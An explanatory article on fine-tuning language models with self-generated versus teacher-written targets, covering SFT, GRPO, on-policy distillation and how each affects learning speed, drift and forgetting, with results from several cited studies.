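# Fine-tuning language models on their own outputs or on a teacher's: learning speed, drift and forgetting

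## What are self-generated targets and external teacher targets?

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model after its initial, general training. Much of the text developers use for it now comes from language models. In one method, a stronger model, the teacher, writes example answers, and a weaker model, the student, learns to imitate them. In another, the model writes its own answers, a checker discards or repairs the bad ones, and training makes the remaining answers more likely. Training on a teacher's text can give the student skills it lacks, but it often also changes the student more than training on its own answers would, and makes it lose older abilities.

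### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given a prompt and the start of an answer (the prefix), it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again.

A target is whatever a training step makes more likely at a given prefix. It can be a single token or a whole distribution over next tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses single tokens. For a prompt x and a target answer y₁ … y_N it lowers the loss

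L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

A token with probability 0.95 adds about 0.05 to this sum, and a token with probability 0.05 adds about 3. Unlikely tokens also produce larger updates.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, exp(L/N). A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token probability 1, and a perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. A "surprising" token is one to which the model gives low probability.

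Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)), summed over the vocabulary. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose a teacher gives "So" and "The" a probability of 0.5 each as the next word, while the student gives "So" 0.99 and "The" 0.01. Forward KL, which puts the teacher's distribution first, is about 1.61. Reverse KL, which puts the student's first, is about 0.64. Forward KL is larger because the student almost rules out a word that the teacher uses half the time. Reverse KL weights each word by the student's own probability, so a word the student rarely produces has little effect on the total. When a student cannot match its teacher exactly, training with forward KL tends to make it cover everything the teacher might write (mode-covering), while training with reverse KL tends to make it settle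 on part of that (mode-seeking).

SFT on a teacher's samples amounts to minimizing the forward KL from teacher to student. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert shows that the expected loss equals this KL plus the teacher's entropy, which training the student cannot change.

Reinforcement learning from a correctness reward needs no target text. The model writes an answer, a program checks the result and returns 1 or 0, and training raises the probability of answers that scored well. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers per prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the answers are all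 right or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) stress this weakness in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) explains that reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model amounts to minimizing the reverse KL divergence to a target distribution. That target is the original model's own distribution, reweighted in favour of rewarded answers.

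### One problem, three answers

In an invented problem, a shop has 5 crates of 12 apples each and sells 18 apples. How many are left? Bold marks the tokens to which a small model would plausibly assign low probability, given the preceding text.

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| The model's own, wrong | 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 18 = 52. The answer is 52. |
| The model's own, minimally corrected | 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 18 = **42**. The answer is 42. |
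| A teacher's, in another style | **Writing** **r** for the **remaining** **stock**, r = 5 **·** 12 − 18 = **42**. |

The corrected answer contains 42 twice, but only the first is surprising, because the model can easily copy the second from the prefix. Of the six bold tokens in the teacher's answer, one corrects the arithmetic and the other five reflect notation and phrasing.

Each answer has 17 tokens, counting every word, number and sign as one. If each bold token has a probability of 0.05 and every other token 0.95, the three answers have perplexities of 1.05, 1.25 and 2.98.

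Real data show the same ordering. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 8B Instruct to measure the perplexity of answers to MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The dataset's reference answers averaged 4.83, versions that the model had rephrased averaged 1.69, and correct answers that it had written from scratch averaged 1.16. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the averages were closer together, at 2.45, 2.11 and 1.34. Averages can also hide high perplexity on individual tokens. In one MATH example, the rephrased answer had peaks about as high as the reference answer's, while the perplexity of the model's own solution rarely rose above 2.

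Targets from an outside author are often surprising to the model being trained, but not always. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) reports that two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama2-13B-chat, assigned lower perplexity to answers by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 than to answers by people.

### Who writes the text, and who sets the target

Who wrote the text a model trains on is a separate question from who decides what each next token should have been, though people often confuse the two. In SFT on a teacher's text, the teacher does both, because each token it wrote is the target for the prefix before it. Other methods split the two roles. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) calls the writer of the text the state source and whatever sets the targets the signal source, where a state is a prompt plus a prefix.

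| Method | Who writes the text | Who sets the target |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's text | The teacher | The teacher, through the tokens it wrote |
| SFT on the model's own filtered text | The model, usually an earlier copy | The same copy; a checker only selects whole answers |
| SFT on the model's own corrected text | The model, apart from the edits | The model at unchanged tokens, the editor at changed ones |
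| On-policy distillation from an external teacher | The model as it now stands | The teacher, through a distribution at each token |
| On-policy self-distillation | The model as it now stands | The same model with extra information in its prompt |

In reinforcement learning, the current model writes the text, as in the last two rows. But the reward is only a score for the answer and doesn't specify a preferred next token.

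On-policy distillation from an external teacher trains the student on prefixes it generates itself, as in self-training, but takes the targets from the teacher, as in SFT on teacher text. For example, the student writes "60 − 18 =" and then 52. Given the same prefix, the teacher might give 42 a probability of 0.9, where the student gave it 0.05. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) presents the method as a way to combine the relevance of reinforcement learning with the dense feedback of distillation. A teacher can score each token separately, whereas GRPO would give all 17 tokens of the wrong apple answer the same negative advantage, including the correct "5 × 12 = 60".

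It matters whether the student or the teacher wrote the prefix because mistakes compound. A student trained only on a teacher's prefixes has not practiced continuing after its own errors. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this concern to a 2011 analysis of imitation learning. An imitator with a small error rate ε on the expert's states can, in the worst case, accumulate total error that grows as εT² over T steps. Consulting the expert on the states the learner itself reaches reduces this to εT, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Lambert treats the result as an analogy for language models, since their losses compare distributions and do not count wrong actions.

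A teacher may fail to recover from an error earlier in the text. After "60 − 18 = 52. The answer is", it might well favour 52, which fits the text so far, over the correct answer, 42. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead after a faulty prefix.

Nie ran a small test in which the student wrote the prefixes and a separate teacher supplied the targets. The teacher was a 0.6-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) had fallen from 0.448 to 0.420 after deliberately harsh SFT. With this damaged model as its only teacher, the student reached 0.466. In this version, the teacher wrote short continuations of the student's prefixes, so it supplied some of the text as well. When the student instead matched a single next-token distribution at each prefix, its score collapsed to 0.040. The test shows that a student can outdo its teacher this way,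 but one small model and one target task are weak evidence of how often this happens.

Training also requires choosing a direction for the KL divergence. Lambert ties reverse KL to sampling from the student, which is right when the training signal uses only the token the student sampled. When the teacher's full distribution is available, either direction works on student text. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) use forward KL in their basic on-policy loss.

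On-policy self-distillation uses the same model as student and teacher. Zhao and colleagues give the student only the problem, while the teacher's prompt adds a reference solution and a request to solve the problem in the model's own way. The student writes the answer, and the teacher copy, frozen at the initial weights, only supplies next-token distributions along it. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, training with forward KL raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps, compared with 37.5% for reverse KL.

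Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same scheme with an expert demonstration in place of the solution. On a set of tool-calling tasks, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% unaided and 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The method aims to train the model to do as well without the demonstration. Some targets can still be unfamiliar to the student even though the teacher is a copy of the same model. Zhao and colleagues found that the two copies differed more on connective and stylistic words than on mathematical tokens.

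### The model's own text can still be off-policy

Strictly, on-policy text is text generated by the current model. Song and Zheng count everything else as off-policy, including answers from an earlier copy of the same student. Each update changes the model's probabilities, so text it generated before training becomes off-policy even though the model wrote it. Having a teacher score the old answers again updates the targets, but the prefixes still come from the earlier model.

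Self-generated targets grow stale as training changes the model that wrote them. Chen and colleagues compare SFT on correct answers from the initial model, SFT on answers regenerated at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts), and reinforcement learning, which samples answers throughout training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) likewise uses "on-policy" to describe only the source of the training histories, regardless of the form of feedback.

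Changing the prompt has a similar effect without any update. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave a model the correct answer as a hint on problems it had failed, kept the explanations that reached that answer, and then trained the model on them with the hint removed. The model wrote these explanations itself, but it sampled them from p(y | x, hint). Training pairs them with the problem x alone, and the model might have been very unlikely to write them from that prompt. Filtering also skews the sample. If a model solves a problem once in twenty attempts and only the successes are kept, every training example for that problem is of a kind the model rarely produces.

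### Origins

These methods began separately. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) used a large translation model to translate its training sentences, with beam search to look for a high-probability output, and trained a smaller model on the results with the ordinary loss. For German to English, one such output held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, but it worked well enough in place of the whole distribution. For reasoning, Zelikman and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own correct samples, restarting from the original weights in each round. Their 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% on a commonsense test where a fine-tuned model thirty times larger scored 73.0%. Agarwal and colleagues then combined fixed and student-written text in generalized knowledge distillation, where a parameter sets the fraction that the student writes, from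 0 (all fixed) to 1 (all on-policy). Three groups proposed on-policy self-distillation at about the same time in 2026.

### Forgetting and drift

Forgetting is a loss of performance on tasks other than the one being trained. Chen and colleagues measure it as the average drop in accuracy across a set of such tasks, from before training to after. Wu and colleagues instead divide each change by the original score. A fall from 50% to 45% is 5 points on Chen's measure and 10% on Wu's, so their figures can't be compared directly. Both measures miss any ability that the chosen benchmarks don't test.

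Drift is distance from the original model, and researchers measure it in the weights, the activations or the outputs. Weight drift can be measured as the size of the difference between the parameters before and after training. Representation drift is the difference between the two models' activations, the internal vectors computed between input and output, on the same fixed inputs. Output drift is the change in the model's output probabilities, usually measured as a KL divergence. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) computes this divergence on prompts from the new task, with the original model's distribution as the first argument.

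These measures can disagree. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights without changing any output. But a slight change in the weights can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely next tokens and so change the rest of the answer.

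## How much less does a model forget when it trains on its own outputs?

How much less a model forgets depends mostly on when it writes the answers it trains on. In two sets of experiments, training on a single batch of answers from the initial model caused about 18% to 30% less forgetting than training on a teacher's answers. GRPO, which samples new answers throughout training, caused at least 95% less on average. However, these comparisons use SFT runs that were not tuned to preserve old abilities, and a later study found that such tuning can close much of the gap.

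### One batch of the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues trained two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen models (1.5 and 7 billion), all instruction-tuned, on one target task at a time. The target tasks were IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge; and Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. After each run they measured the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other two, on MATH and on two safety tests.

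For SFT, the models trained on answers written by Llama 3.3 70B. For a variant called Self-SFT, each model wrote its own training data before training began, with five answers per prompt. A checker removed the wrong answers from both datasets, so they did not differ in correctness. GRPO also used five answers per prompt.

The results for the two larger models, in percentage points, were:

| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
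|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative drop is an improvement. Across the six cases, SFT lost an average of about 25 points and GRPO about 0.5. On IFEval, GRPO learned less than SFT, which could partly explain why it forgot less. On Countdown, GRPO learned more than twice as much as SFT and still lost nothing.

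SFT also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the initial Llama 8B won 41.6% of comparisons. It won 11.6% after SFT on MMLU and none after SFT on Countdown. After GRPO on any of the three tasks, it won at least 41.2%. The model probably scored zero because it used the format of Countdown answers in conversation, since it seems unlikely that training on arithmetic puzzles erased everything it knew.

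GRPO differs from SFT in much more than who writes the text. Self-SFT isolates authorship better, because it keeps the ordinary SFT loss and changes only the source of the answers. These are the drops for the two smaller models:

| Model and target task | SFT | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
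| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Scores dropped by an average of about 21 points with SFT, 17 with Self-SFT and 0.6 with GRPO. In three of the six cases, the model forgot more after training on its own answers than after training on the teacher's. Nearly all of Self-SFT's average advantage over SFT comes from IFEval. On MMLU and Countdown together, scores dropped by between 23 and 24 points with both kinds of SFT.

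So a model can forget a lot even when it trains only on its own correct outputs. The results for the small models may overstate this forgetting, because Chen and colleagues trained them with a learning rate of 1e-4, twenty times the rate they used for the larger models.

### Refreshing the answers during training

In Self-SFT, the training answers become less like the model's current outputs as the model changes. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each epoch and trained on them with the ordinary SFT loss. They ran this variant, Iterative-SFT, on the two Qwen models with IFEval and MMLU as targets, and trained until its target accuracy matched SFT's. Iterative-SFT reached similar or higher accuracy with little or no forgetting.

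Iterative-SFT gives no negative weight to wrong answers and has no KL penalty, so a model can retain its abilities without these two parts of reinforcement learning. Self-SFT goes through the same answers twice, while Iterative-SFT moves on to new ones, so part of the benefit might come from avoiding repetition, regardless of which version of the model wrote the text. Chen and colleagues also did not report Iterative-SFT results on Countdown, where ordinary SFT did some of its worst damage.

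Training on outputs saved from an earlier run can limit forgetting almost as well as training on the current model's own outputs. Chen and colleagues saved the answers that a model produced during a GRPO run and later used them for SFT. The new model gained slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more. The saved answers were off-policy by then, but they came from many successive stages of one model's training.

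In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into Trajectory-Mixed Supervision, a method that needs no reward. They first run ordinary SFT on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and save ten checkpoints. Each checkpoint generates one answer to every training prompt. They then train a new copy of the model from the initial weights. The target is the original reference answer a quarter of the time, and otherwise an answer from a randomly chosen checkpoint. The method requires a second training run and generating answers from all ten checkpoints.

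For Qwen 2.5 7B, they report:

| Source of the targets | MATH score after training on MATH | Average drop on the other target tasks | ARC-Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.5 | – | 88.8 |
| Teacher (SFT) | 83.4 | 41.2 | 53.5 |
| Initial model (Self-SFT) | 81.1 | 33.8 | 68.4 |
| Model at the end of SFT (Final-SFT) | 82.0 | 37.0 | 59.8 |
| Ten checkpoints, plus 25% reference answers | 83.9 | 2.8 | 86.9 |
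| Current model (GRPO) | 85.8 | 1.6 | 88.4 |

ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions that none of the methods used for training. The methods rank in the same order on both measures of forgetting for the other models in the study, which have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Self-SFT reduced the average drop by 18% to 30% relative to SFT, and the checkpoint mixture reduced it by 89% to 94%.

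Khan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reference answers stay fixed while the model changes, so late in training the updates force the model back toward wording it has moved away from. Their evidence is that the loss on held-out problems starts to rise partway through SFT. Their own log supports this only in part, because about two thirds of the drop in ARC-Challenge score came before that rise. While the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH, its score fell from 66.9 to 52.3 before the held-out loss reached its minimum, and then to 45.2 afterward.

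The second explanation is that training on one reference answer per prompt teaches the model to abandon other valid solutions. Across many sampled answers per problem, the entropy of the final results, which is higher when the answers are more varied, fell from 2.45 in the initial 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.85 after SFT. It fell less after training on the checkpoint mixture (1.28) and after GRPO (1.35). With 100 attempts at each problem, the SFT model solved 66% of problems, compared with 74% for the model trained on the mixture.

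A test of which checkpoints to use fits this second explanation better. With Qwen 2.5 3B, drawing answers only from the first third of the checkpoints gave an average target score of 64.7 and a drop of 4.5 on other tasks. Drawing from all ten gave a score of 70.8 and a drop of 2.3, and drawing from roughly the last third gave 71.9 and 2.0. Yet when every answer came from the fully trained SFT model, the drop was 35.1. The last few checkpoints should write much like the final one, so it is odd that training on their answers caused so much less forgetting, unless the variety of answers per prompt matters a lot. But variety can't fully explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues kept up to five correct answers per prompt for Self-SFT and their models still forgot heavily. The gap between 2.0 and 35.1 needs to be replicated before it is used to support an explanation.

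Mixing a model's own text into the training data for a new task can also protect its old abilities. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the latest checkpoint answers a small number of prompts from earlier tasks, and its high-scoring answers are added to the training data as ordinary SFT examples. Using its low-scoring answers worked worse than ordinary replay, so the quality of the answers still matters. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that model-generated text can replace the original pretraining data for replay with no loss of performance.

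### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A model that learns less of a new task usually forgets less too, so comparing single runs can mislead. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules, then compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions or tool use, and measured forgetting with six benchmarks that cover common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming.

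SFT and GRPO used the same prompts. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote up to 16 answers to each maths prompt, and the researchers kept one that was correct. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. GRPO used only a right-or-wrong reward, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

They plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its score on the older benchmarks, kept the models within two points of the best available trade-off and fitted a curve for each method. GRPO's curve stayed almost flat, so models became more accurate on the new task with almost no loss on the older benchmarks. SFT's curve fell in all three domains. In maths, even small gains came with sharp losses. In chemistry and tool use, the models kept some of their older abilities at moderate accuracy but lost them quickly as accuracy rose further. Part of the difference between domains may come from the teachers,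 because R1's long reasoning is probably less like a small Qwen model's writing than GPT-4o's answers are.

The pattern also appeared in robot control. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to pick up a can kept more of its skill with drawers when the training used reinforcement learning than when it used SFT on another model's successful attempts.

These curves show a gap between reinforcement learning and SFT on outside text, but reinforcement learning differs from such SFT in two ways. It samples from the current model, and it usually lowers the probability of wrong answers. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four objectives:

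| Who writes the answers | Uses correct answers only | Uses wrong answers as well |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| An outside source | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, which amounts to SFT on fresh, correct samples from the model itself. SimPO, a preference method, trains a model to make a correct answer more probable than a wrong one by a margin. Here the wrong answers came from an external model.

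1–0 Reinforce retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, and SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. Whether the current model wrote the text therefore mattered more than whether training used wrong answers. The test involved one task and one small model. It also didn't include training on the model's own older answers, so it can't show whether the model forgot less because it wrote the text itself or because the text came from its current version. Self-SFT does train a model on its own older answers, and its results suggest the second explanation.

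### The dispute over the cause

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in a harder setting and explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, on seven question-answering datasets in sequence. With SFT on the datasets' answers, its score on the science dataset fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence. Its score on MMMU, a general benchmark it had not trained on, fell from 52.1% to 40.1%. With reinforcement learning instead, the MMMU score rose to 54.2%.

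Chen and colleagues interpret Lai and colleagues' original explanation as implicit regularization, in which a particular way of estimating the advantage limits the updates, while Shenfeld and colleagues interpret it as learning from negative examples. In the June 2026 version of the paper, Lai and colleagues credit a selective update mechanism, in which reinforcement learning updates come mostly from prompts the model can already answer sensibly. SFT pushes the model toward the reference answer on every prompt, even when that answer is far from anything the model would write.

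Several ablations narrow the possibilities:

- **The KL penalty.** Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO and found a similar balance of gain and drop, except for the Llama models on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues left it out of their language-model and robot runs. Lai and colleagues also concluded that it was not the main cause. A penalty on distance from the original model is therefore unnecessary in most of these settings, though it may have helped Llama on IFEval.
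- **Written-out reasoning.** Lai and colleagues compared training with and without a chain of thought, and concluded that it was not the main cause either.
- **GRPO's advantage estimate.** Chen and colleagues replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does without it. The clearest case is Qwen 7B on Countdown. REINFORCE gained 11.9 points and SFT 10.4, but SFT lost 29.2 points elsewhere and REINFORCE lost none. Other cases are weaker. On Countdown with Llama 8B, REINFORCE gained only 7.5 points against GRPO's 60.4, so its good retention proves little. On IFEval with the same model, it lost 7.7 points against GRPO's 3.4, which leaves room for the advantage estimate to help.
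- **Wrong answers.** 1–0 Reinforce ignores them and still retains old abilities, so learning from mistakes is unnecessary. SimPO uses them and forgets anyway, so they are insufficient when the text comes from outside.

None of these tests rules out prompt selection as a reason for the reduced forgetting. If a model never solves a problem, REINFORCE with a reward of 0 or 1 makes no update on it, and neither does GRPO. Self-SFT provides better evidence, because its filter removes any problem that the initial model failed in all five attempts, and the models still forgot a great deal. Selecting solvable prompts is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, at least when the answers are stale, but it could still help. A direct test would train the student on a teacher's answers to only those problems that the student sometimes solves. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Shenfeld and colleagues ran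 one.

The ablations favour fresh sampling over the other explanations, but they all start from SFT runs that forget badly. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate of 1e-5 for SFT and 1e-6 for reinforcement learning, and this tenfold difference alone could produce some of the gap in forgetting.

### Tuning SFT to preserve old abilities

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the reported forgetting comes from the choice of training settings. People normally choose the learning rate and batch size that give the best score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues also measured the loss of older abilities, and found that settings with nearly equal gains on the new task could cause vastly different amounts of forgetting.

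They retested the worst case that Chen and colleagues had reported, Llama 8B trained on MMLU, where SFT lost 38.5 points. When they tried to reproduce the original settings, they got similar results. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch, SFT on the teacher's answers gained more on MMLU than the original SFT run, matched GRPO and caused essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had found that a lower learning rate reduced gains as well as forgetting, but they tested this on Self-SFT and did not report varying the batch size. For a fixed number of epochs, a smaller batch gives the model more updates, which can make up for each update being smaller.

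Joshi and colleagues then compared SFT with the on-policy self-distillation method of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, in which the model writes the text and a copy that has seen a demonstration supplies the targets. For each method they chose the settings with the best sum of new-task gain and change in older abilities. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, were:

| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | Self-distillation gain | Self-distillation drop |
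|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods are about equal on the first two tasks. The tool-use figures are less certain, because the test has only 97 examples and the researchers used them both to choose the settings and to report the results. On the bar exam questions, training on the model's own text was clearly better. When forgetting was limited to three points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3.

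Self-distillation also kept forgetting mild over a wider range of learning rates, and did less damage when the rate was set too high. This helps anyone who can't test many settings or doesn't know which old abilities to check. But if the researchers judged settings only by the new task, they could still choose self-distillation settings that lowered older abilities by several points for almost no extra gain.

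These results weaken the claim that outside text causes severe forgetting by itself. They do less to explain the trade-off curves in *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues had already varied the learning rate and batch size. Both groups trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the same chemistry dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT reached high accuracy only with substantial forgetting, while Joshi and colleagues found a gain of 34.6 points with only 1.4 points of forgetting. The lowest SFT learning rate Shenfeld and colleagues tried was 1e-5, so gentler settings might have improved their SFT curve. In both studies, the last few points of accuracy came with disproportionate forgetting. When Joshi and colleagues chose the settings with the highest chemistry score, SFT gained another 2.2 points but forgot another 7.1.

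Joshi and colleagues did not test Self-SFT or Iterative-SFT, so nobody has shown how much refreshing the answers helps once SFT uses gentle settings. Most of the forgetting they saw was on tests where the model must write out code, a solution or a refusal, and multiple-choice scores changed much less. Studies that rely on multiple-choice tests may therefore understate forgetting, and some of the forgetting may be a lost ability to produce an answer in the right form.

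### Larger models and other kinds of task

Most direct comparisons of training on outside text and training on a model's own text use models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest use 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the SFT part of their chemistry experiment at 7 and 14 billion and found that larger models started with better general abilities but faced the same trade-off. They did not run reinforcement learning on language models of those sizes. Joshi and colleagues repeated their comparison with Qwen 2.5 14B and again found that suitable settings avoided most of the forgetting.

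*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models with up to 80 billion parameters and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. SFT on a mixture of general instructions and legal or medical text reduced scores by an average of 12.7% relative to the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reduced them by 2.7% under matched training conditions. The study also tested GRPO, which does train on the model's own samples, on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters in the legal domain. On average, GRPO caused about as little forgetting as DPO, though some models lost more in the group of skills covering following instructions, using tools and citing sources.

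They ran DPO on a fixed dataset, so training can preserve old abilities without fresh samples from the model. This seems to conflict with the SimPO result, since SimPO also learns from fixed pairs of answers but forgot as much as SFT. One difference is that only DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and the averages that Thede and colleagues report do not control for how much each method learned.

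The range of target tasks is narrow too. Most have a correct answer that a program can check, which lets researchers filter or reward a model's own outputs. For IFEval and MMLU, Khan and colleagues had to use scores from Llama 3.3 70B as the reward, and they measured the IFEval gain on its training prompts. Little of this evidence comes from teaching a model open-ended writing or conversation, where its own answers are harder to judge.

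Studies often use reinforcement learning to test the effect of training on a model's own outputs, but it also changes the number of samples, the weight of each answer and usually the learning rate. The comparisons that change only the text and keep the ordinary SFT loss are Self-SFT, Iterative-SFT, SFT on saved GRPO answers and the checkpoint mixture. Self-SFT is the only one of these that takes all its text from the model before fine-tuning, and the only one that still causes severe forgetting.

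## Which kind of target teaches faster?

A model that rarely solves the training problems itself usually learns faster from a teacher's text. Once it solves a fair share of them, on-policy distillation can add the same accuracy with far less computation. Models often learn more from a weaker teacher whose writing suits them better than from the strongest one available.

### Four meanings of speed

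One method can be faster than another because it needs fewer optimizer steps (updates of the weights), fewer training examples, or less computation, including the computation for generating and scoring text. People also call a method faster when it ends at a higher accuracy. These measures often disagree. Lu trained Qwen3-8B-Base by on-policy distillation on a single maths problem, for 20 steps of 256 sampled answers each, and the student came close to its teacher's score on AIME 2024. That is very fast per step and per problem, but the student generated 5,120 answers and the teacher scored them all, which made the run less computationally efficient than training on varied problems.

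Neither source consistently gives higher final accuracy. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, SFT on teacher text gained more on IFEval, and GRPO gained more on Countdown. Iterative-SFT needed several rounds of new answers to match SFT on teacher text.

### What a correct answer costs

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it takes 1/p attempts on average to produce one correct answer to train on.

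| p | Average attempts per correct answer | Chance that five attempts all fail | log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3% | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 59% | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 95% | 4.6 |
| 0 | unbounded | 100% | – |

The last column measures how much the model can learn from the correct answers. Discarding the wrong answers multiplies the probability of each correct one by 1/p, so the KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the original is log(1/p). When p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the model needs fifty times as many samples on average to produce a correct answer, but that answer is less than seven times as informative by this measure. Self-generated targets therefore take few samples to produce mainly where the model has little left to learn.

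A teacher's answer takes no more work to produce when the student does badly, and published answers can be reused. It can also contain steps that the student would almost never write. Lu describes SFT as adding support for new tokens, after which methods based on reverse KL can choose among outputs the model can already produce. Missing facts are the clearest case, because the student can hardly find them by sampling more answers. Qwen3-8B answered 18% of questions about a company's internal documents correctly before training on the documents, and 43% afterward.

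### A higher learning rate for self-generated text

Raising the learning rate makes a model learn more from each of its own answers. Chen and colleagues ran Self-SFT, which trains on correct answers from the initial model, at learning rates of 1e-5 and 1e-4, for 2 and 10 epochs. The model typically reached high accuracy on the target task only at the larger rate, where it often forgot severely. At the smaller rate it forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy, even after 10 epochs.

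Self-SFT may have needed more epochs at the smaller learning rate, since ten epochs at a tenth of the rate apply only half as much total learning rate as two epochs at the full rate. Smaller batches might also help Self-SFT, as they helped SFT on teacher text combine high gains with little forgetting. In these runs, though, the settings at which Self-SFT learned quickly also caused much of the damage that people hope to avoid by using self-generated text.

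### The Thinking Machines comparison

Lu's October 2025 experiments at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, are the best-known comparison of training compute. They start from Qwen3-8B-Base after SFT on 400,000 prompts, with answers written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. This starting model scored 60% on AIME 2024, and Lu compared ways of raising the score to 70%. Compute is given below in units of 10²⁰ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training.

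| Method | AIME 2024 | Student's cost | Teacher's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on about 2 million prompts | 70% (extrapolated) | 15 | 34 |
| On-policy distillation, about 150 steps | 70% | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Lu derives three ratios from these figures:

- **9 times cheaper.** This assumes that the teacher's answers for SFT already exist, so SFT costs 15 and on-policy distillation costs 0.82 + 0.84.
- **About 18 times cheaper.** This is an estimate in GPU hours. Scoring text is easy to spread across many processors, so the teacher's share takes little time. Leaving it out gives 15 / 0.82.
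- **30 times cheaper.** This also charges SFT for generating the teacher's answers, which gives (15 + 34) / (0.82 + 0.84).

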